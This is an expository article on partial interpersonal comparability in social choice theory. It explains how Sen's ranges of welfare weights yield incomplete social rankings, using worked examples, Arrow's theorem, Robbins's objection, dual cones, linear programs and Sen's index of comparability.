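# Partial interpersonal comparability and social rankings from ranges of welfare weights

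## Comparing welfare between people

Partial interpersonal comparability is the idea that an observer can compare different people's welfare to some extent, but not exactly. It belongs to social choice theory, which studies how judgements about a group can be based on its members' interests or preferences. The economist Amartya Sen explained the idea in his Nobel lecture of December 1998, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, using the example of the Emperor Nero and the burning of Rome. Most people readily accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost. They can accept this without having an exact scale for measuring each person's gain or loss.

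Sen (1970) had worked the idea out almost thirty years earlier, in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*. He observed that only two extremes seemed to have received attention until then. Alfred Marshall had treated the welfare of different people as fully comparable, and Lionel Robbins had treated it as not comparable at all. The verdict on Nero is inconsistent with Robbins's position but does not require Marshall's. Sen proposed allowing every reasonable way of weighing one person's gains against another's, and keeping only the rankings on which they all agree. How much this adds depends on which comparisons between people are possible, and on how much can be ranked without any.

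### What the welfare numbers mean

A social state is a complete description of an outcome for everyone concerned, such as the result of a policy. Person i's welfare function gives each social state x a number, uᵢ(x), for how well that person fares in it. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, face three social states.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's welfare | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's welfare | 2 | 3 | 1 |

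If the measurement is ordinal, only the order of the numbers in each row matters. Ana does better in x than in y, and 400 and 7 would show that just as well as 4 and 1. If the measurement is cardinal, the relative sizes of one person's gains matter too, so we can also say that Ana gains three times as much in moving from y to x as in moving from z to y. Only the unit and the zero are arbitrary, as with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, but whichever of two days warmed up more in Celsius also warmed up more in Fahrenheit.

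Neither kind of measurement lets us compare Ana's row with Ben's. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes two familiar ways to do so. A comparison of levels has the form "Ana in x is at least as well off as Ben in y". A comparison of gains has the form "Ana's gain in moving from y to x is λ times Ben's loss", where λ is a number. An observer may be able to make one of these comparisons, both or neither. For example, a doctor might know which of two patients is worse off without knowing which of them a drug would help more, or the other way round.

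Social choice theorists express these possibilities as invariance conditions. Each condition specifies which rescalings of people's welfare numbers add no information and requires the social ranking to stay the same under all of them. In the formulas below, u is the original set of numbers, v is the rescaled set, φ is any strictly increasing transformation, and a and aᵢ are positive.

| Assumption | Rescalings that must leave the social ranking unchanged | Comparisons between people that keep their meaning |
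|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | vᵢ = φᵢ(uᵢ) | None |
| Cardinal non-comparability | vᵢ = aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | None |
| Unit comparability | vᵢ = auᵢ + bᵢ | Gains |
| Ordinal level comparability | vᵢ = φ(uᵢ) | Levels |
| Full comparability | vᵢ = auᵢ + b | Levels and gains |

Under cardinal non-comparability, each person's welfare scale has its own unit aᵢ and zero bᵢ, and an observer may change Ben's without changing Ana's. Unit comparability requires any change of unit to be the same for everyone but lets each person's zero change separately. Full comparability requires both changes to be the same for everyone. A condition that permits more rescalings leaves less information for a social ranking to use.

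### Sums and the Pareto ranking

Utilitarians rank social states by the sum of everyone's welfare. On the numbers above, x ranks above y by 6 to 4. If we measure Ben's welfare in a unit one fifth the size, his numbers become 10 in x and 15 in y, although his welfare hasn't changed. The sums are then 14 and 16, so y ranks above x. Under cardinal non-comparability, the two sets of numbers contain the same information, so a rule that ranks x and y differently on each set violates the invariance condition.

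The general reason is visible in one line. After a rescaling with own units and own zeros, the difference between the sums for x and y is

Σ vᵢ(x) − Σ vᵢ(y) = Σ aᵢ[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)].

The zeros bᵢ cancel when one total is subtracted from the other, so adding welfares does not require comparing levels. The units remain, but if everyone has the same unit a, it factors out of the sum and cannot change the sign. If the units differ, the sign may depend on them whenever one person gains and another loses.

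Maximin ranks social states by the welfare of the worst-off person, so it requires comparable welfare levels rather than comparable units. On the original numbers, it ranks x above y because the lowest figures are 2 in x and 1 in y. Unit comparability permits subtracting 10 from both of Ben's figures. Ben is then the worst off in both states, with −8 in x and −7 in y, so maximin ranks y above x.

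The Pareto ranking avoids all of this. It puts x at least as high as y only if nobody is worse off in x. To apply it, an observer checks each row separately, and no increasing transformation of a row can change the result. It requires only ordinal welfare and no comparison between households, but it is incomplete (Boadway and Bruce 1984). This is a serious drawback, because if Nero enjoyed the fire at all, he would have been worse off without it, and the Pareto ranking cannot place an unburnt Rome above a burnt one.

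### Orderings, ties and unranked pairs

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, defines an ordering as a ranking that is reflexive, transitive and complete. Reflexive means that every state is at least as good as itself. Transitive means that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. Complete means that for any two states, at least one is at least as good as the other, so a ranking is incomplete if it leaves some pair of states unranked. The ranking by sums has all three properties, with x first at 6, y second at 4 and z last at 1.

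A quasi-ordering is reflexive and transitive but may be incomplete. The Pareto ranking of the same three states is an example. Ana and Ben both do better in x than in z, and both do better in y than in z, so z ranks below x and y. Ana does better in x than in y, but Ben does better in y, so x and y are an unranked pair, meaning that neither is ranked at least as high as the other.

Two states are tied, by contrast, when each is ranked at least as high as the other. Suppose a fourth state, w, differs from x only in the colour of the buses and also gives Ana 4 and Ben 2. The Pareto ranking ties w with x. The difference matters when a state improves. If Ana's welfare in x rises from 4 to 5, the improved state ranks above w, but it still does not rank above y, because Ben is better off in y.

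### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could improve on the Pareto ranking using only each person's own ordering of the social states. The rule had to produce a complete ordering for the group whatever the individual orderings were. If everyone preferred x to y, the group had to rank x above y. The group's ranking of x and y could depend only on how people ranked those two states, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nobody could be a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all of these conditions when there are at least three social states and a finite number of people, at least two.

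Majority voting is a plausible rule, but it does not always produce an ordering. Roberts repeats the old example of three voters, in which the first prefers x to y to z, the second y to z to x, and the third z to x to y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is a cycle.

Arrow's impossibility remains even if each person's welfare is cardinal, and so reflects how strongly they feel, as long as it cannot be compared with anyone else's. Sen proved this in his 1970 monograph, since published in an expanded edition as *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (2017).

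The reason is the independence condition, which lets the group use only two numbers for each person when it ranks x against y. An observer who is free to choose the unit and zero can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. Dividing Ana's 4 and 1 by three and subtracting a third gives 1 and 0, and a different choice of unit gives 1,000 and 0, so the group can learn from her numbers only that she prefers x. Cardinal measurement goes beyond an ordering by giving the relative size of a person's gains, but comparing gains requires at least three states, and independence allows only two. The cardinal problem therefore reduces to the ordinal one, which Arrow had already shown to be insoluble.

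Comparing welfare between people makes it possible to satisfy Arrow's other conditions. Roberts reports a 1977 result that, with unit comparability alone, the rules that satisfy them are those that rank states by a weighted sum of welfares, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. (When two states have equal sums, other information may decide between them.) Each w is a welfare weight, the number that multiplies one person's welfare in the sum, and only the ratios between weights matter. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal. Comparisons of levels lead instead to maximin if the rule must also treat everyone alike and show a mild concern for the worse off. List also considers a third kind of comparison, in which a welfare of zero marks the same dividing line for everyone, say between a good and a bad condition. Of the eight standard assumptions that List reviews, the ones that allow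 a rule meeting Arrow's conditions are exactly those that give meaning to at least one of the three kinds of comparison.

### Does social choice need comparisons?

Some social choice rules, such as the Borda count and relative utilitarianism, avoid both dictatorship and the assumption that welfare is comparable between people by giving up independence. The Borda count gives a state one point for every state that a person ranks below it, and adds up the points across people. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's welfare so that their worst state counts 0 and their best counts 1, and then adds. These rules are counterexamples to the conclusion, drawn by many theorists in the 1970s, that social choice must either compare people's welfare or be dictatorial. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) defends a weaker version of that claim.

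The drawback of relative utilitarianism is that its ranking of two states can depend on a third that nobody proposes to choose. On Ana's and Ben's numbers, it gives x a total of 1.5 and y a total of 1.25. Suppose z were far worse for Ana, at −11 instead of 0, while her welfare in x and y stayed the same. Her rescaled welfare in y would then be 0.8, and the totals would be 1.5 for x and 1.8 for y, which reverses the ranking.

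Baccelli argues that these rules do compare people. A cardinal scale fixes where each state lies between a person's worst and best, whatever the unit and zero, and relative utilitarianism compares those positions across people. The Borda count compares ranks, which are facts about people but not amounts of welfare. Giving up independence helps only because it allows such comparisons, and it is not always necessary. If each person's welfare is positive and has a natural zero, so that only the unit is arbitrary, one can rank states by the product of everyone's welfare. Multiplying Ben's figures by five then multiplies every product by five, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Baccelli concludes that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons either of welfare or of other personal data.

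Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already considered a claim of this kind and thought it not very profound, since even picking a dictator involves comparing something. They have a point about how general the claim is, but the revised claim has a practical use that the version they considered lacks. Relative utilitarianism in effect gives each person a welfare weight of one divided by the distance between their worst and best states. If the most Ana can lose is her life and the most Ben can lose is an afternoon, the rule counts the two distances as equal. This is one way of weighing Ana against Ben, and it needs a defence like any other.

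### Robbins's objection

Arrow left comparisons out because he shared the view, common among economists by the 1940s, that they had no meaning. The best-known source of this view is Robbins (1932), an essay on the nature of economic science. Robbins criticized a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound is worth less to a person the more pounds they have, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. He replied that the premise concerns only how one person values successive pounds, so it cannot be used to compare what a pound is worth to two different people.

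Robbins supported this with a test. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, no question or observation can settle it. Even a blood test would not measure satisfaction. If a visitor from another civilisation insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, his hosts may find this hateful, but they cannot show that he is wrong. Robbins concluded that comparing satisfactions is "essentially normative" and has no place in pure science.

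This thesis is narrower than the one economists took from it. Robbins granted that people compare satisfactions every day, and thought that general convenience or ethical principle could justify treating people as equally capable of satisfaction. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reprinted as Robbins (1997), he called the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod over this very slender.

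Sen replies, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, that it is hard to see how people could understand much about other minds without comparing them with their own. He also argues that the comparisons need not concern mental states. A destitute person may learn to take pleasure in small things, and a measure of pleasure would then understate the deprivation. An observer could instead compare incomes, or what Sen calls capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to live well. Comparing incomes gets round Robbins's test, since incomes can be inspected, but people can still disagree about whether income is the right thing to compare. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) acknowledge the difficulty in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. The formal theory accepts any numerical indicator of how people fare, but someone must first choose comparable indicators, and thoroughly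 rational observers can disagree about the choice.

List concedes most of what Robbins said about evidence for mental states themselves. If two people matched in every choice, expression and measurable response of the nervous system, the evidence would still not rule out that one of them feels everything a thousand times more strongly. The idea goes back to the Victorian economist W. S. Jevons. List denies that this makes comparisons impossible. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evidence also fails to settle how to translate a foreign language, yet people translate anyway, with the help of convention. An observer can likewise compare people's welfare by assuming a constant link between outward signs and welfare, or by giving certain conditions the same ethical significance for everyone.

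Sen's remaining point is that very precise comparisons may not be necessary. This does not by itself answer Robbins, who denied that there was any test, rough or exact, but it reduces how much an observer has to assume. To dismiss the visitor's claim about his caste, an observer needs a premise strong enough to exclude a ratio of ten to one. The judgement about Nero needs a much weaker premise, because so many Romans lost their homes that their combined loss would outweigh his gain even if he felt everything ten times as keenly as they did.

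## How a set of weights yields an incomplete ranking

Sen expressed rough limits, such as a factor of ten between Nero and any other Roman, as a set of welfare weights. Multiplying Ben's welfare by a weight has the same effect on a sum as changing the unit used to measure it, so anyone unsure of the right unit for Ben is also unsure of his weight. Cardinal non-comparability permits every combination of positive weights, while unit comparability permits only one. Sen's construction works for both cases and for any set in between. His monograph explains it informally in one chapter and formally in the next, *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings* (1970).

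### From weights to a ranking

Suppose that Ana and Ben face three new social states.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's welfare | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Ben's welfare | 12 | 4 | 13 |

Ana and Ben disagree about every pair, so the Pareto ranking leaves all three pairs unranked.

The observer starts with how much a change affects each person. In moving from z to x, Ana gains 4 and Ben loses 1. The observer then chooses an admissible set, which contains every weighting that seems reasonable. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so Ben's weight can stay at 1 while Ana's weight, t, varies. Suppose t can range from 1/2 to 2, so that neither person counts more than twice as much as the other. For each value of t, the observer multiplies the differences by the weights and adds them, which gives 4t − 1 for the move from z to x. This sum rises from 1 when t is 1/2 to 7 when t is 2. Because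 it is positive for every admissible t, x ranks above z.

For n people, write w = (w₁, …, wₙ) for a weighting and W for the admissible set. The weighted difference between x and y is

D_w(x, y) = Σ wᵢ[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)],

and x ranks at least as high as y if and only if D_w(x, y) ≥ 0 for every w in W. If the sum is also positive for at least one weighting, x ranks strictly above y. If it is zero for every weighting, the two states tie. If it is positive for some weightings and negative for others, the pair is unranked. In the example, this happens to two of the three pairs.

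| Comparison | Weighted difference | At t = 1/2 | At t = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x minus z | 4t − 1 | 1 | 7 | x above z |
| x minus y | 8 − 6t | 5 | −4 | Unranked |
| y minus z | 10t − 9 | −4 | 11 | Unranked |

Each difference changes sign at a break-even weight, where Ana's gain or loss offsets Ben's. These weights are 1/4 for x and z, 0.9 for y and z, and 4/3 for x and y. The order of the three states stays the same between these weights.

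| Ana's relative weight | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | z, x, y |
| Between 1/4 and 0.9 | x, z, y |
| Between 0.9 and 4/3 | x, y, z |
| Above 4/3 | y, x, z |

A range from 1/2 to 2 allows the last three orders. The only comparison they share is that x comes before z, so the intersection ranking contains only that comparison.

The observer must use the same weighting for both states in a comparison. Over the range, the weighted total for x, 12t + 12, runs from 18 to 36, and the total for z, 8t + 13, runs from 17 to 29. These intervals overlap, but x has the higher total at every weighting in the range. When x has its lowest total, 18, z has 17, and when z has its highest total, 29, x has 36.

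### Why the result is a quasi-ordering

The intersection ranking is reflexive because the difference between a state and itself is zero under any weighting. To see that it is transitive, take any three states a, b and c. For each weighting,

D_w(a, c) = D_w(a, b) + D_w(b, c),

since the welfare numbers for b cancel. If a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, both terms on the right are zero or more for every admissible weighting. So is their sum, and a therefore ranks at least as high as c.

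Being unranked is not transitive. In the example, x and y are unranked, and so are y and z, but x ranks above z. This could not happen if the unranked pairs were ties, because two states that both tie with y must also tie with each other.

The ranking also includes every comparison in the Pareto ranking. If nobody is worse off in a than in b, each difference is zero or more, so their sum with positive weights is also zero or more. If somebody is also better off, the sum is positive and a ranks strictly above b.

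Removing weightings from the admissible set preserves every "at least as high" judgement and may add others. If V is a non-empty subset of W, any sum that is at least zero for every weighting in W is also at least zero for every weighting in V. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, proves the corresponding result for sets of utility functions. A strict ranking can weaken to a tie but cannot reverse. For example, y ranks strictly above z when t ranges from 0.9 to 1.05, but the two states tie if 0.9 is the only admissible value.

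At one extreme, the observer admits every combination of positive weights, and the intersection ranking is the Pareto ranking. We have just seen that it contains all the Pareto judgements, and it adds no others. If someone is worse off in a than in b, raising that person's weight while keeping everyone else's at 1 eventually makes the loss outweigh all the gains, so a does not rank at least as high as b. In the example, Ben loses 1 and Ana gains 4 in moving from z to x, so giving Ben more than four times Ana's weight blocks the ranking of x above z. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, also admits weightings that give some people zero, and likewise obtains the Pareto ranking from the full set. Adding these weightings doesn't change which states rank at least as high as which others, because a weighted sum that is never negative while a weight is positive can't become negative when that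 weight reaches zero.

At the other extreme, the observer admits a single weighting. Each state then has one total, and any two totals can be compared, so the ranking is complete. With t = 1, the totals for x, y and z are 24, 22 and 21, so x ranks first, y second and z third.

### A complete ranking without exact weights

A range of weights can still give a complete ranking. If Ana's relative weight t lies between 0.95 and 1.05, 8 − 6t is at least 1.7 and 10t − 9 is at least 0.5, so x ranks above y and y above z. This order is complete even though the observer cannot say whether Ana or Ben should count for more. Any range between 0.9 and 4/3 gives the same order, and 4/3 is about 48 per cent larger than 0.9.

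This holds for any finite list of states. If no two states have equal totals under a given weighting, some region around that weighting preserves the whole order, because a small change in the weights changes each total only slightly and there are finitely many gaps between totals. The size of the region depends on the gaps. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby 1975) characterizes the least interpersonal comparison needed to rank any two given states. For x and y in the example, it is enough to know whether Ana's relative weight is above or below 4/3. Blackorby's procedure lets a person's importance vary from one pair of states to another, giving a larger say to those who feel strongly about that pair, and produces a nested sequence of partial orderings. The proof of transitivity above does not cover such a procedure, because the proof applies one weighting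 to all three pairs.

The result fails if the states can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose we add a fourth state in which Ana has 13 and Ben has 11. Compared with x, Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 1, so the weighted difference is t − 1. The range from 0.95 to 1.05 leaves this pair unranked, and so does the narrower range from 0.999 to 1.001. More generally, if every division of welfare is possible, any two weightings with different ratios rank some pair of states in opposite orders, so only exact weights give a complete ranking.

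Sen's point that social decisions may not need very precise comparisons is plausible when the gains and losses are very unequal. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, gives the examples of transferring wealth from the very rich to the very poor and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Sen's point is much less plausible for setting a tax rate, where each option differs only slightly from the next and a small change in the weights may reverse their order.

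A person can also choose one state without ranking all of them. In the example, x ranks at least as high as each of the others whenever t lies between 1/4 and 4/3. Someone who knows only that t is in this range, where the highest weight is more than five times the lowest, can choose x without deciding between y and z.

### The two cones

Pivato describes Sen's model as a weighted sum in which the weights are an unknown member of a convex cone. A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members, and it is convex if it also contains the line segment between any two of them. In the example, Ana's weight can be plotted on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number moves a point along the same ray from the origin and leaves every ranking unchanged, so each ray represents one weighting. The weightings with t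 between 1/2 and 2 fill a wedge whose edges pass through the points (1, 2) and (2, 1).

A second diagram shows differences in welfare, with Ana's gain on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. The difference between x and z is the point (4, −1). For a single weighting, a straight line through the origin, at right angles to the weighting's ray, separates differences with positive weighted sums from those with negative ones. Each further weighting tilts the line and excludes a slice of the first weighting's positive half. The region that remains is also a cone, known as the dual cone. It contains exactly the differences whose weighted sum is at least zero for every admissible weighting.

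In the example, the dual cone is the wedge that contains all gains for both people and has edges through (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The difference x − z is (4, −1), which lies inside the cone, so x ranks above z. The difference between x and y is (−6, 8), which lies just outside one edge, and the reverse difference, (6, −8), lies outside the other, so neither x nor y ranks at least as high as the other.

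The edges give the worst terms on which a trade is acceptable. At one edge, Ben may lose 1 if Ana gains at least 2, and at the other, Ana may lose 1 if Ben gains at least 2. These terms explain, without reference to weights, why x ranks above z. In z, Ana has 8 and Ben has 13. Taking 1 from Ben and giving Ana 2 is a trade on the worst acceptable terms, and it leaves Ana with 10 and Ben with 12. Giving Ana another 2 without taking anything more from Ben then leads to x.

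As the wedge of weights narrows, the dual cone widens. With two people, the angles of the wedge and the dual cone add up to 180 degrees. If the observer admits all positive weights, the wedge and the dual cone are each a quarter of the plane, and the dual cone gives the Pareto ranking. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, a 2024 text, also treats Pareto dominance as a special case of a ranking defined by a cone. A range from 1/2 to 2 gives a wedge of about 37 degrees and a dual cone of about 143 degrees. A single weighting has no width, and its dual cone is half the plane, so every difference or its reverse falls inside it. The exact angles have no ethical meaning, because measuring Ben's welfare in a smaller unit would change them. Sen proposed a separate index for the degree of comparability.

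Danan uses the same correspondence in the other direction. The proof starts with the welfare differences accepted under a ranking, shows that they form a closed convex cone, and recovers the set of weights from it. This set is unique, so we could infer the limits of someone's admissible weights from a sufficiently full record of their rankings, even if they had never thought in terms of weights.

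A ranking defined by a cone of differences does not depend on where people start. A gain of 4 for Ana and a loss of 1 for Ben counts as an improvement whether Ana begins at 8 or at 800. Someone who wants to give priority to the worse off may object to this. Widening the range of weights does not answer the objection, because it makes the ranking less complete without making it sensitive to levels. Other constructions still rank by agreement but replace the weighted sums. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, for example, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) require the ranking to favour transfers from better-off to worse-off people, and use sets of functions that transform each person's welfare before adding.

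### Checking the corners

The table of weighted differences above uses only the weights 1/2 and 2, though the range contains infinitely many. These two are enough because the weighted difference changes linearly with t, so if it is at least zero at both ends, it cannot be negative in between.

With more people, the admissible set may be a polyhedron, a region with flat faces and finitely many corners. Suppose we fix the scale by making the weights add up to 1, and call the corners w¹, …, wᵐ. Every weighting in the polyhedron is an average of the corners, w = λ₁w¹ + … + λₘwᵐ, where the λs are zero or more and add up to 1. The weighted difference is then the same average of the differences at the corners:

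D_w(x, y) = λ₁D_w¹(x, y) + … + λₘD_wᵐ(x, y).

If no term on the right is negative, the left side can't be negative either. So if x does at least as well as y at every corner, it does so everywhere.

The set of weights sometimes has very few corners. Suppose everyone agrees on who is worst off, second worst off and so on, and agrees that a worse-off person's weight should be at least as large as a better-off person's. With three people, the corners are the weightings that count the worst-off person alone, the two worst off equally, and all three equally. A policy then ranks at least as high as doing nothing exactly when the running total of gains, starting from the worst off, never falls below zero. A policy that gives 3 to the worst-off person and takes 2 from the second worst off and 1 from the best off has running totals of 3, 1 and 0, so it passes. If the best-off person lost 2 instead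 of 1, the last total would be −1, and the policy and doing nothing would be unranked.

The corner test also shows that the ranking depends on the extreme weights. If one adviser sets t at 1/2 and another sets it at 2, they agree on exactly the rankings that all advisers with values from 1/2 to 2 would agree on. Adding a thousand advisers who favour t = 1 would not rank x above y. The construction attaches no probabilities to the weights, so a value that an observer thinks barely reasonable can block a ranking as effectively as one that seems almost certainly right. Any particular ranking is therefore only as well justified as the exclusion of the weights just outside the set.

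### Linear programs for many people

For larger groups, listing the corners can become impossible. Suppose that no person's weight may exceed r times anyone else's, where the ratio bound r is greater than 1. At each corner, some people have r times the weight of the rest. Every way of dividing the group into two non-empty parts produces two corners, because either part can have the larger weight. A group of n people therefore has 2ⁿ − 2 corners, or 1,048,574 for a group of twenty.

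Fortunately, this set has a shortcut. The weighting least favourable to a change gives the people who lose r times the weight of the people who gain. If the change passes under that weighting, it passes under all of them. So x ranks at least as high as y exactly when

total gains ≥ r × total losses,

where the gains and losses are those of moving from y to x. In the example r is 2. Moving from z to x brings a gain of 4 and a loss of 1, which passes. Moving from y to x brings a gain of 8 and a loss of 6, which fails because 8 is less than 12.

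The shortcut is not available if the limits differ from pair to pair. An observer may be confident about comparing two neighbours with similar lives to within a factor of 1.2, but able to compare either of them with a stranger only to within a factor of 5. A linear program can deal with such cases. It finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum subject to limits that are themselves linear. Write dᵢ for person i's gain in moving from y to x, and rᵢⱼ for the largest factor by which i's weight may exceed j's. The program is

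minimize Σ wᵢdᵢ

subject to wᵢ ≤ rᵢⱼwⱼ for every pair of people, Σ wᵢ = 1, and wᵢ ≥ 0.

The weights must add up to 1, so a negative sum cannot fall without limit as all the weights increase together. For twenty people there are at most 380 pairwise limits, and a standard solver can find the minimum without checking every corner of the set of weights.

If the minimum is zero or more, x ranks at least as high as y. A second program finds the maximum of the same sum under the same limits. If the maximum is zero or less, y ranks at least as high as x. If both are zero, the states tie. If the minimum is negative and the maximum is positive, the pair is unranked.

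The solver also reports the weighting at which it found each value. For x and y in the example, the minimum is −4/3, which occurs when Ana has two thirds of the total weight (t = 2). To rank x above y, an observer needs a reason to exclude every value of t above 4/3, not just t = 2, because the sum is negative at all of them.

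## How much comparability a set of weights assumes

Limiting the weights is the same as limiting how freely an observer may rescale people's welfare numbers. Cardinal non-comparability allows each person any positive factor, while unit comparability requires a common one, and Sen wanted to fill the space between them with "a continuum of intermediate assumptions". (Sen (1972) later corrected the article in a one-page note, *Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability*.) The simplest such assumption gives each person their own factor but limits the ratio between any two factors:

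vᵢ = aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ ≤ r × aⱼ for every pair of people i and j.

If r is 1, the assumption is unit comparability, and as r grows without limit, the assumption approaches cardinal non-comparability. If r is 2, an observer may double Ana's numbers and leave Ben's alone, but may not triple Ana's. The factors act as weights in the sum, so r also bounds the ratio of the weights.

Unlike the other classes of rescaling, bounded rescalings can combine into one that is not permitted. Under the standard assumptions, two changes of unit in a row make another permitted change of unit, so the same rescalings are permitted wherever an observer starts. With r at 2, however, doubling Ana's numbers twice multiplies them by 4, which is outside the bound. If a rule had to give the same ranking before and after every permitted rescaling, as the standard invariance conditions require, repeated rescaling would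 extend that requirement to factors of 4, 8 or 1,000, and the assumption would become equivalent to cardinal non-comparability. The intersection ranking avoids this by starting from one set of numbers, computing the sum under every rescaling within the bound, and keeping only the comparisons on which all the sums agree. It therefore depends on the observer's starting numbers.

### Gains against r times losses

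Let G be the total gains in moving from y to x, and L the total losses. Under a uniform bound, x ranks at least as high as y exactly when G ≥ rL, and y ranks at least as high as x exactly when L ≥ rG. The pair is therefore unranked if G/L lies strictly between 1/r and r.

*Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) describes a planner who can rank two states when one person gains much more than the other loses, but struggles when the gain and the loss are similar. The ratio bound r defines how close they must be to count as similar. If r is 2, a gain of 10 outweighs a loss of 5, but a gain of 10 and a loss of 6 leave the two states unranked.

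Suppose a policy takes 1 from each of a million people and gives 1,000 to one other person. The total loss is a thousand times the gain, so doing nothing ranks above the policy for every r up to 1,000. An observer could suspect that the gainer feels everything a hundred times as keenly as anyone else and still reject the policy. At r = 1,001, the gainer's weighted gain can reach 1,001,000, which is more than the others lose, and the two options become unranked. No value of r ranks the policy above doing nothing, because equal weights are always admissible and the losses exceed the gain under them.

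The same arithmetic supports a policy that takes 1,000 from one person to give 1 to each of a million others. Many people would object to imposing a grave loss on someone for trivial gains to others. Raising r above 1,000 would leave this policy unranked, but not for the reason they object to it. They object to adding up small gains at all, and their objection has little to do with how precisely anyone can compare those gains.

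A uniform bound can also leave too many policies unranked when they affect large groups. Suppose 600,000 people gain 1 each and 400,000 lose 1 each. Total gains are only 1.5 times total losses, so r = 2 leaves the pair unranked. The policy lowers weighted welfare only if the losers' average weight is more than 1.5 times the gainers'. If the observer's doubts concern individual quirks unrelated to the policy, both groups should include people with high and low weights, and the two averages should be close. The observer can then limit the losers' average weight to, say, 1.2 times the gainers', and the policy counts as an improvement. This would be a mistake if the losers had something relevant in common, such as an illness that made every loss harder to bear.

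### Different bounds for different pairs

Separate bounds for different pairs, wᵢ ≤ rᵢⱼwⱼ, can imply bounds for pairs that the observer never considered. Suppose the observer can compare Ana with Ben to within a factor of 2, and Ben with Cara to within a factor of 2. Ana's weight is at most twice Ben's, and Ben's is at most twice Cara's, so Ana's is at most four times Cara's. By the same reasoning, Cara's weight is at most four times Ana's. A policy that gives Ana 5 and takes 1 from Cara therefore passes, although nobody has compared the two directly. If Cara lost 2, Ana would need to gain at least 8.

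A direct comparison of Ana with Cara excludes further weightings only if its bound is tighter than the one the chain implies, as a bound of 3 would be but a bound of 10 would not. In general, the effective bound between two people is the smallest product of bounds along any chain that connects them. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a shortest-path algorithm can find the effective bound.

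A long chain of good comparisons can leave the people at its ends almost incomparable. If twenty people stand in a row and the observer can compare each with the next to within a factor of 1.2, the first and last can be compared only to within a factor of 1.2¹⁹, or about 32. One reliable comparison between the first and last may therefore help more than a slight improvement in every link.

Bounds can also contradict each other. Suppose an observer holds that Ana's weight is at least twice Ben's, that Ben's is at least twice Cara's, and that Ana's is at most three times Cara's. The first two judgements make Ana's weight at least four times Cara's, so no positive weights satisfy all three. Written as upper limits, the judgements are w_B ≤ ½w_A, w_C ≤ ½w_B and w_A ≤ 3w_C. Chaining them from Ana back to Ana gives w_A ≤ 3 × ½ × ½ × w_A = ¾w_A, which is impossible for a positive weight. In general,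 positive bounds contradict each other exactly when the product of the upper limits around some such cycle is below 1. This can happen only if the observer says that some people must count for more than others. Judgements of the form "within a factor of 2" cannot contradict each other, since equal weights satisfy all of them.

The bounds need to be checked for contradictions before computing a ranking. Contradictory bounds leave the admissible set empty, which makes every statement about all of its members trivially true. A program that applied the definition mechanically would then rank every state at least as high as every other, so all states would tie.

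### Sen's index of comparability

With many pairwise bounds, it is hard to see at a glance how much an observer has assumed. Sen's index of the degree of partial comparability condenses them into one number between 0 and 1. For each ordered pair of people, it takes the lowest admissible ratio of their weights and divides it by the highest:

cᵢⱼ = inf(wᵢ/wⱼ) ÷ sup(wᵢ/wⱼ).

Here inf and sup are the lower and upper limits of the ratio over the admissible set, and cᵢⱼ is 0 if the ratio has no upper limit. The index d is the average over all ordered pairs in a group of n people:

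d = Σ cᵢⱼ / n(n − 1), summing over all i ≠ j.

Under unit comparability, each ratio of weights has a single value, so d is 1. If all positive weights are admissible, d is 0. If the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's can range from 1/2 to 2, d is 1/4. For Ana, Ben and Cara, if two of the ratios have a bound of 2 and the third has the implied bound of 4, the values of c are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/16, and d is about 0.19.

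Because d is an average, two rankings can have the same degree of comparability without either containing the other. Suppose one observer can compare Ana with Ben exactly but cannot compare Cara with either of them. The values of c are 1, 0 and 0, so d is 1/3. Another observer can compare every pair to within a factor of √3, about 1.73, which also makes d equal to 1/3. Only the first observer can rank a change in which Ana gains 4 and Ben loses 3, and only the second can rank one in which Ana gains 4 and Cara loses 1.

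*Collective Choice and Social Welfare* therefore adds conditions of regularity and symmetry to partial comparability. Strong symmetry requires that, for some choice of starting units, the upper limit of wᵢ/wⱼ be the same for every ordered pair. If that limit is r, the lower limit is 1/r, and d is 1/r². If the admissible set also contains every weighting within these limits, a higher d means a smaller set, and the rankings form a nested series from the Pareto ranking at d = 0 to a complete ordering at d = 1. Strong symmetry is not necessary for this nesting. If each set contains every weighting that its pairwise bounds allow, the rankings are nested as long as tightening the bound for one pair never loosens it for another.

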